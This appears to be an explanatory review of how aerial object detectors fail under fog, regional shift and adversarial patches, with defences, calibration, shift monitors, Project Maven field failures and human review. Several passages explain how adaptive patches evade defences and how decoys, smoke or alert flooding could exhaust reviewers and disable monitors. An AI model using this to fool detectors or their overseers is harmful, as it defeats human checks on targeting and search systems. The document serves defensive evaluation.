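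Training on patches takes an especially large amount of computation. *IPG* (2025) explains that a patch can sit in so many places relative to the objects that making a new one at every training step is impractical. A patch of 40 × 28 pixels fits into a 640 × 640 image in 368,413 positions. If each patch took 200 rounds to optimise, one training step would need roughly 200 times the usual computation. Overhead detectors have fewer positions to cover, because an attacker will usually put the patch on or right beside a vehicle.

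The loss of accuracy in fog and low contrast seen in classifiers is a further concern, and comparable figures for overhead detectors are lacking.

Wang and colleagues avoid the inner step in ARMOR. They use the box labels to blank out the background of training images and to paste random patches on the objects. The detector has to recognise a partly covered car without help from its surroundings. Neither change requires an attack on the model, so the extra computation should be small.

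ARMOR is the only method in this group with published tests of weather and patches together on an overhead detector. Against a patch made specifically to attack it, its average confidence stayed above a threshold of 0.5, but in bad weather it was only just above, so the detector would still miss some cars. The test covers only one street. A detector that has learned to ignore surroundings may also lose useful context where cars are only a few pixels long.

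### Finding and removing patches

Some defences leave the detector as it is and clean the image first. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, describe one that needs no examples of patches. It relies on two clues:

1. A patch has little to do with its surroundings. The software measures the mutual information between each small window and its neighbours, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.
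2. A patch may have a different image quality. The software compresses the picture again at several settings and measures how much each area changes.
3. It averages the two maps, keeps the highest fifth of the values and removes small isolated spots.
4. SAM, a general model that outlines everything in an image, supplies exact shapes. The software paints a shape black if more than half of it lies within the marked area.

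On 288 street-level photographs of people, PAD changed the clean-image mAP of three detectors by −0.3 to +0.5 points. For Faster R-CNN, one printable patch lowered mAP from 96.1% to 50.4%, and PAD raised it back to 84.6%. Natural-looking patches were harder to find, and PAD located 31% to 81% of them.

The second clue is weaker in physical attacks. A pattern pasted into an image file has its own compression history, but a printed pattern is photographed and compressed with the rest of the scene. Jing and colleagues acknowledge this and found the first clue more useful in physical tests.

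*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences under the same conditions, using 94 patches and 94,000 images. The table shows five of the defences. AP50 is measured on people wearing patches meant to hide them and averaged over 11 detectors. The last column gives the lowest score for any combination of detector and attack.

| Defence | How it works | Mean AP50 (%) | Lowest AP50 (%) |
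|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | looks for areas unlike clean images, with a generative model | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | uses the two clues above | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | runs a detector trained to find patches | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | smooths areas with abrupt pixel changes | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| SAC | outlines patches with a trained network | 60.9 | 20.6 |

The three best defences have nearly the same average score, but their lowest scores differ by up to 15 points. The lowest score matters more when an attacker can choose the patch. The defences also differ in speed, with NutNet taking about 71 milliseconds per image and PAD about 30 seconds. PAD would need about 16 minutes for a 4K drone frame cut into 32 tiles.

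NAPGuard located patches best, but NutNet prevented more attacks, so a vendor's figure for patches found is a poor measure of protection. Training on more varied patches helped some defences much more than others. Against a pattern absent from the training data, SAC's AP50 rose from 4.2% to 71.3%, while Ad-YOLO's rose only from 18.3% to 22.4%.

An attacker who knows the defence can design a patch to evade it. Such attacks easily bypassed SAC but had little effect on PAD. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to the complexity of SAM, which makes it hard to calculate how to change a patch. This does not guarantee resistance, since an attacker could search by trial and error instead.

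Certified defences offer a proof of robustness, but only for a limited number and size of patches. Zheng and colleagues tested two of them against a single patch, and both kept the AP50 of YOLOv3 at about 69%, compared with 87% for NutNet. One of the two, ObjectSeeker, needs exponentially more computation as the number of patches grows, so it is poorly suited to overhead images, where every vehicle in a convoy could carry a patch.

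Neither study includes fog, night flights or aerial images. The closest evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues, who photographed printed patches by phone from 3 to 9 m away at five light levels. In dimmer light, the defences worked less well and the attacks worked better. Detection scores with defences in place were also lowest when the patch faced the camera, as a patch on a roof does when a drone looks straight down.

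PAD's steps could cause further problems in aerial images. On a car 40 pixels long, a roof patch the size of the one Du and colleagues printed covers about 11 × 7 pixels, and the step that removes isolated spots could discard it. In fog, PAD would still keep the highest fifth of its map, even if haze had hidden the clues that separate a patch from its surroundings.

In the physical test, PAD often misidentified people as patches and painted over them, so several defences with lower digital scores outperformed it. The same could happen to a ship on open water or a lorry on snow, because each is a compact shape unlike its surroundings. Nobody has measured this in aerial images. Testers could run the defence on images without patches and count the real objects it removes in each condition.

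Removing the pattern also leaves part of the car covered. Even a random patch on the roof seriously harmed detection in Woo and Lee's tests, and a black rectangle of the same size might do the same. A removal defence therefore works best with a detector that has learned to recognise partly covered cars. ARMOR's training aims to teach this, but combining it with a removal defence is untested.

### The choices side by side

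The measured effects in the table come from different detectors and datasets, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable between rows. "No evidence" means that none of the studies discussed here measured the effect.

| Choice | Natural shift | Attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images of the condition | +10 points in real fog | no protection on one street | flights and labelling; clear air: no evidence |
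| Synthetic weather | up to +32 points in synthetic fog, ground camera | better ranking, confidence still very low | −5.2 points in clear air, ground camera |
| Generated images | +4 to +23 points in a new region; +2.7 on VisDrone | no evidence | days of computing; original region: no evidence |
| NDFT | +2.3 points on UAVDT, +4.4 on VisDrone | no evidence | none by day; can lower AP on high flights |
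| Adaptation to unlabelled images | +32 points in synthetic haze; losses in a new region | no evidence | clear air: no evidence |
| Second sensor | +15 points from adding infrared on DroneVehicle | simulated probabilities only | extra hardware and alignment |
| Adversarial training | aerial detectors: no evidence; classifiers lose accuracy in fog | helps against the attacks used in training; aerial patches: no evidence | lower accuracy on clean images; heavy computing |
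| Random patches and blanked backgrounds (ARMOR) | confidence of 0.85 in synthetic weather, one street | confidence of 0.62 under a patch, against 0.14 with weather training alone | confidence of 0.92 on clean images; tiny objects: no evidence |
| Patch removal | no evidence | mean AP50 from 31% to 76%, people at ground level | can erase real objects; up to 30 seconds per image |

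## Deciding in service when to trust the output

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recogniser. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the recogniser first received data from a sensor searching for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor searching for several missiles from nearly overhead. With this second set of data, it was right about 25% of the time but reported about 90% confidence.

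Simpson blamed the training data. The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the viewing angle, so the test does not isolate the effect of angle. It still illustrates the problem for an operator in the field, who sees only the 90% confidence, because measuring the 25% accuracy required knowing where the missiles were.

### Why confidence fails under shift

A detector is calibrated when its scores match how often it is right. Of all the boxes with a score of 0.8, for example, about 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. The tester sorts N boxes into groups by score and computes

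ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

where n_b is the number of boxes in group b, acc_b the share that are correct and conf_b their mean score. In this invented example, haze makes the detector overconfident.

| Mean score | Boxes in clear air | Correct | Boxes in haze | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | 88 | 60 | 36 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 54 | 140 | 42 |

In clear air, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.02 and 0.06, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.04. In haze, both gaps are 0.30, so the ECE is 0.30. With all results in one group, the Air Force recogniser would have an ECE of 0.65.

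Training fits a detector's scores only to the training images. Many detectors compute a score as s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a weighted sum of features. The score keeps rising with z, even where the training set had no examples. If an unfamiliar shadow pushes z from 2 to 4, the score rises from 0.88 to 0.98, although there is no more evidence of a missile.

Label shift can also make scores too high. A score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one that the box is correct. If the detector moves to a region where targets are ten times rarer relative to their lookalikes, those odds fall to 0.9 to one, a 47% chance, even if the pixels and the score are the same.

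Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured this effect with 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained on overhead or everyday images. They trained a small classifier on each encoder and added synthetic cloud, sensor noise and motion blur to four sets of overhead scenes. Under medium cloud, mean accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. Mean expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.034 to 0.400 for the encoders pretrained on overhead images, while the general encoders had a mean ECE of 0.241. Almost every model became overconfident.

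The features of the overhead encoders changed less under corruption, which may have kept their confidence high. That explanation is based on correlations, and one encoder, Panopticon, had stable features but the fewest overconfident errors. The models were also classifiers whose encoders were not retrained for the task, so the figures do not apply to a fully trained detector.

Temperature scaling, a standard remedy, divides z by a constant T that the developer chooses on clean images. With T = 1.5, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.81 in both clear air and cloud, so the method cannot correct an error that appears only in cloud. In tests by Lehmann and colleagues, the overhead encoders still had an ECE of 0.403 under medium cloud after temperature scaling. Replacing the final layer with one based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

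Calibration error covers only the boxes a detector draws, so it ignores missed objects. Suppose an image shows 100 cars in fog and a detector draws ten boxes, each with a score of 0.9. If nine are correct, its calibration error is zero but its recall is 9%. *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) found a related problem with YOLOv5 on everyday photographs, where the usual calibration error for detectors rose slightly under mild shift and then fell as the shift grew worse. A report on calibration should therefore always include recall.

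For tiny objects, calibration also depends on how a correct box is defined. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied people in infrared drone images, some so small that a box lying on the person can still fail the IoU cut-off. Training the detector to match its confidence to IoU raised the calibration error in all three contrast groups. A training target based on the distance measure NWD gave lower errors than the IoU target when they also used NWD to judge correctness. A rescue team that only needs a location should check calibration with a location tolerance in metres, because an IoU cut-off can make useful detections look overconfident.

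Changing the confidence threshold recovers only part of the lost performance. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, trained a monitor to estimate, from one unlabelled image, a detector's recall and false alarms at every threshold. They tested it on people in everyday photographs with 17 kinds of degradation. The best threshold ranged from about 0.28 on clean images to 0.05 on pixelated ones. Letting the monitor choose the threshold raised mean F1 from 0.641 to 0.660, and the best possible fixed threshold for each condition would have reached only 0.662. Such a monitor may therefore be most useful for warning the operator that recall is low.

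### Project Maven in snow and in the tropics

The best-known figures from military use come from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. York (2024) relays them from Bloomberg in *NYT*, a Kyiv Independent article. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's rate was closer to 60% and fell to 30% in snow.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, describes similar failures elsewhere in a 2026 interview with The Wire China. Algorithms that had become good enough in deserts were at most 30% accurate in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, they could not recognise tanks, or tell intact tanks from those with their turrets blown off.

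The US military then collected satellite images of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms. Detection scores that had dropped to between 10% and 30% began to recover. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes overnight retraining, while in the other interview she stresses that the recovery took time. Both can be true, since a single round of training is much faster than collecting and labelling the images for it.

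These accounts are good evidence that moving a detector to a new region can disable it, but the percentages are hard to use. They come without a GSD, a number of images or a definition of accuracy, so a score of 30% could mean that the detector missed 70% of tanks or that 70% of its boxes were wrong. An operator would respond differently to those two failures. Maven's developers also struggled to compare the algorithms with people because they lacked a baseline for human accuracy.

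### Watching for shift during use

An operator rarely knows the true boxes during a flight, so recall is out of reach. A shift monitor checks instead whether recent images still resemble those on which the team measured recall. Building one takes five steps:

1. Choose features. These can be numbers from a late layer of the detector, or simpler measures such as brightness, contrast and boxes per image.
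2. Collect a reference set for each tested condition. If day and night share one set, an ordinary night flight will look like a shift because it contains no day images.
3. Compare a window of recent images with the reference set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses D = max |F_recent(z) − F_reference(z)|, the largest gap between the shares of images whose feature value is at most z.
4. Set an alarm rate. With a large reference set and a false alarm rate of 5% per window, the alarm threshold is about 1.36/√n for n independent images, or 0.34 for 16 images and 0.17 for 64.
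5. Measure the delay between the start of a shift and the alarm.

At one window a minute, a 5% false alarm rate produces three false alarms an hour, which is high for continuous use. A rate of one in 1,000 reduces this to one every 17 hours, but the monitor will then miss milder shifts. If a monitor tests 512 features separately at 5%, about 26 will exceed the threshold in every ordinary window, so each feature needs a much stricter threshold.

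Treating neighbouring video frames as independent also causes false alarms, because they are not. Taking one frame a second helps, but a 64-frame window then takes 64 seconds to fill, during which a drone flying at 10 m/s covers 640 m. If fog begins partway through a window, the mix of clear and foggy frames may not set off the alarm, and the delay can approach two full windows.

Almansour and Tonguz tested ready-made monitors on overhead images. They trained three networks to classify scenes in the RESISC45 dataset, then used two other datasets, AID and UC Merced, as the shifted data. The accuracy of the smallest network, ResNet-18, fell from 97.5% to 88.2% on AID and from 98.2% to 84.4% on UC Merced.

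One comparison covered eight window-level methods from two software libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, with windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Larger windows generally caught more shifts. On UC Merced, the Cramér–von Mises test, which is related to the KS test, had a high detection rate even with 16 images, while a method based on Hellinger distance needed many more. The KS test ran faster in Alibi-Detect than in NannyML, so a team choosing a method should also time the software it will use.

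Other methods judge each image alone. The table shows four of the six such methods tested from a third library, PyTorch-OOD, with a ResNet-18 model on the UC Merced dataset. AUROC is the chance that a shifted image gets a higher anomaly score than an ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | What it measures | AUROC | False alarms when it catches 95% of shifted images | Time per image |
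|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | highest class probability | 0.724 | 83.0% | 0.25 ms |
| MaxLogit | highest raw class score | 0.726 | 83.4% | 0.15 ms |
| Mahalanobis | distance from the training features | 0.773 | 85.4% | 3.71 ms |
| ReAct | score after limiting unusually strong features | 0.732 | 83.9% | 0.69 ms |

The single-image methods are fast enough for a drone but too inaccurate to decide on their own which images to reject. The published times come from a Tesla T4, a data-centre processor, and exclude the time taken to run the network itself. For window methods, they also exclude the wait for the images that fill the window, which could be much longer than the calculation. The tests used scene classifiers, and a detector may respond to shift differently, so a team would need to repeat them with its own model.

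A shift alarm also does not measure how often the model is wrong. ResNet-18 was still right on 84% of the UC Merced images, and a detector can miss objects in images that look ordinary. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, therefore trained a monitor to predict whether a detector had missed a person, by comparing the detector's features with those of DINO, a general vision model. On everyday photographs, recall was 64.3% over all images and 84.5% over those the monitor accepted. The second figure excludes the people in rejected images, whom someone still has to find. In rain, snow and fog, the monitor had a smaller advantage over simpler ones, at 71.4% against 68.3% for the best of three that look for unfamiliar images.

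### Why an image-level alarm can miss a patch

Fog changes the whole image, but an adversarial patch changes only a small part. A 40 × 28 pixel patch on a car roof covers 0.27% of a 640 × 640 tile and touches at most 6 of the 400 cells in a feature grid with 32-pixel spacing. Each cell also responds to the pixels around it, so the patch's effect spreads somewhat, but averaging over the grid will still dilute it. A monitor that uses such averages could classify the image as normal while the detector misses the car.

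Using the highest anomaly score in the tile instead of the average would make a patch easier to detect, but it would also cause false alarms for skylights, solar panels and market stalls. The patch-removal methods in the section on training have the same weakness.

In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) check each box separately by comparing its features with those of familiar objects whose boxes have the same size and the same contact with the image edge. This limits the false alarm rate for small boxes as well as large ones, which matters in overhead images. The check might expose a decoy that the detector labels as a truck, but it cannot find a truck that a patch has hidden, because the detector draws no box around it.

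Comparing frames could help with hidden objects. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitors for driving, describes a family of methods that look for disagreement over time or between sensors. For an overhead detector, useful signs would include:

- a tracked car that vanishes in the middle of an open road and reappears later
- a vehicle whose score collapses at one viewing angle and recovers at the next
- a new object in a car park, visible in a comparison with yesterday's image, that has no box
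- a box that appears only after software blanks out part of the scene

The first two checks need at least one view in which the patch fails. If a patch works in every frame, the detector never starts a track. Comparison with an earlier image avoids that problem, but it needs accurate alignment and will also react to shadows, puddles and ordinary parked cars. The last check requires many extra detector passes. A team should test these checks with its own patches before relying on them.

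### From error rates to a decision

Suppose an area of 10,000 km² holds 50 targets. The table compares a search in good conditions with one in poor conditions.

| | Good conditions | Poor conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 40% |
| False alarms per km² | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Targets found | 40 | 20 |
| Targets missed | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| All alerts | 1,040 | 3,020 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 3.8% | 0.7% |
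| Review time at 30 seconds per alert | 8.7 hours | 25.2 hours |

Recall halves, but the review time per target found rises almost sixfold, from 13 to 76 minutes. Even in good conditions, 96% of alerts are false because targets are so rare.

Whether an alert justifies action depends on what an error costs. If acting on a real target brings a benefit B and acting on a false one costs C, action pays on average when the probability p that the alert is real satisfies

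p > C / (B + C)

For a rescue team, checking an empty site might take one hour, and finding a person might be worth 50 hours of searching. The minimum probability p that an alert is real is then 1/51, or about 2%. Visiting every alert is therefore worthwhile in good conditions, where 3.8% are real, but not in poor conditions, where 0.7% are. The minimum for a weapon is far higher. If it were 80%, the Air Force recogniser would pass on its stated confidence of 90%, even though its real accuracy was 25%.

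When a detector raises no alerts, its recall determines how far the team can lower its estimate that someone is there. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a missing person is in a certain valley and the detector finds nobody. With a recall of 80%, the chance that the person is there falls to 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), or 17%. With a recall of 40%, it falls only to 38%, and the team should probably not rule out the valley.

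Both calculations depend on the detector's recall on the day, which a team can estimate by placing its own vehicles or mannequins at known positions in the search area. If the detector finds 8 of 20, the 95% interval for recall is about 22% to 61%. This is wide, but it excludes the 80% from the clear-weather test.

### Responses to a doubtful result

An operator who suspects that the detector is failing has five main options.

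| Response | Where it helps | Cost | How an attacker could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain and mark the area as unsearched | prevents false reassurance | the area still needs a search | make smoke so that the operator abstains |
| Fly lower | small objects, haze | at half the altitude, about twice the flying time | shoot at or jam the closer drone |
| Revisit | passing fog, a bad viewing angle | another full search | move between passes |
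| Use another sensor | infrared at night, radar through cloud | equipment, alignment and extra false alarms | prepare a cover or decoy for that sensor |
| Require human confirmation | false alarms | staff time and delay | flood reviewers with decoys |

Having a person confirm each alert cannot recover the 30 targets that produced no alert in poor conditions. Finding those targets requires a new search of the whole area, a better sensor or a lower threshold. Lowering the threshold would add to the 3,000 false alarms.

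A drone that covers a strip 1 km wide at 100 km/h needs 100 hours to search such an area once, and 200 hours at half the altitude because the strip is half as wide. A second pass at the original altitude would add another 100 hours. If the misses on the two passes were independent, recall would rise from 40% to 64%. In lasting fog the detector would mostly miss the same targets twice, so the second flight should wait for different weather or view the area from a different angle.

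An extra sensor is most useful when it fails for different reasons than the other sensors. Weighting the sensors by the forecast creates the weak points described in the section on training. *TRIM* notes that extra sensors used only for monitoring are not always worth their cost.

Discarding low-confidence predictions works worst under distribution shift. When Lehmann and colleagues dropped the least confident 10% of predictions, accuracy rose on clean images, but the gain shrank towards zero as corruption increased and became a small loss for a few models. A safer rule uses conditions that do not depend on the detector's score, such as altitude, camera angle and visibility. If a flight falls outside the tested conditions, the software can mark the area as unsearched, whatever the detector's confidence.

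### People who confirm detections

US forces use Maven's detections through Maven Smart System, where human analysts review and validate the AI's labels. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* argues that the software can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. In one exercise, about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. The system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran.

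Manson is less confident about the checking. According to GZERO Media (2026), the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Manson warns that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Settling this disagreement would require a count of how often reviewers approve a wrong detection, which output per day does not measure.

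In the search example, suppose reviewers confirm 95% of real targets and reject 98% of false alarms. In poor conditions, they would pass on 19 real targets and 60 false alarms. If fatigue lowered the rejection rate to 90%, they would pass on 300 false alarms, and only 6% of the detections they passed on would be real targets.

An attacker can cause that fatigue on purpose. Fifty decoys that each trigger an alert on 20 flights produce 1,000 alerts, or more than eight hours of review. The decoys only have to fool the detector, so painted outlines like those at the Engels-2 air base, or printed patterns that cause false boxes, might be enough. The attacker gains if reviewers start to approve or reject alerts without looking, or if the operator raises the threshold to reduce the load and misses real targets. Smoke could also set off a shift monitor so often that its users switch it off.

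Several measures can limit the damage:

- Software can group repeated alerts from one place, so that a fixed decoy takes one review instead of 20. An attacker could then park a real truck beside it, so the group should reopen when the image changes.
- Supervisors can mix known targets and known false alarms into the queue and measure how many the reviewers judge correctly. This uses some of the reviewers' time.
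- Reviewers can judge the image before they see the label and score, which makes automatic agreement harder but slows them down.
- A limit on alerts per person per hour protects attention. Alerts above the limit have to wait, and the operator should report them as unreviewed.

Confirming that an object is present does not establish what it is doing there. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. Finding the vehicle would count as a success in any measure of recall or precision, but deciding who was inside required other evidence.

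Investigations after the event are also one of the few ways to measure errors in service. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported in 2026 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the team that assesses civilian casualties at US Central Command from ten people to one. With fewer people checking outcomes, wrong detections are less likely to be found and reported to the team that retrains the model.

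### What the rules require

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Suppliers must state accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Where relevant, their security measures must address inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes, which would include adversarial patches. The Act also requires human oversight, with suppliers making overseers aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

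Whether an overhead detector counts as high-risk depends on its use. A detector that finds people for border guards would generally qualify, but not one that counts antelope. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

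The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of weapon systems with autonomous functions. The tests must consider adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures, which could include waiting for fog or fixing an adversarial patch to a roof. A detector that only passes bounding boxes to an analyst may fall outside the directive, since it covers weapon systems.
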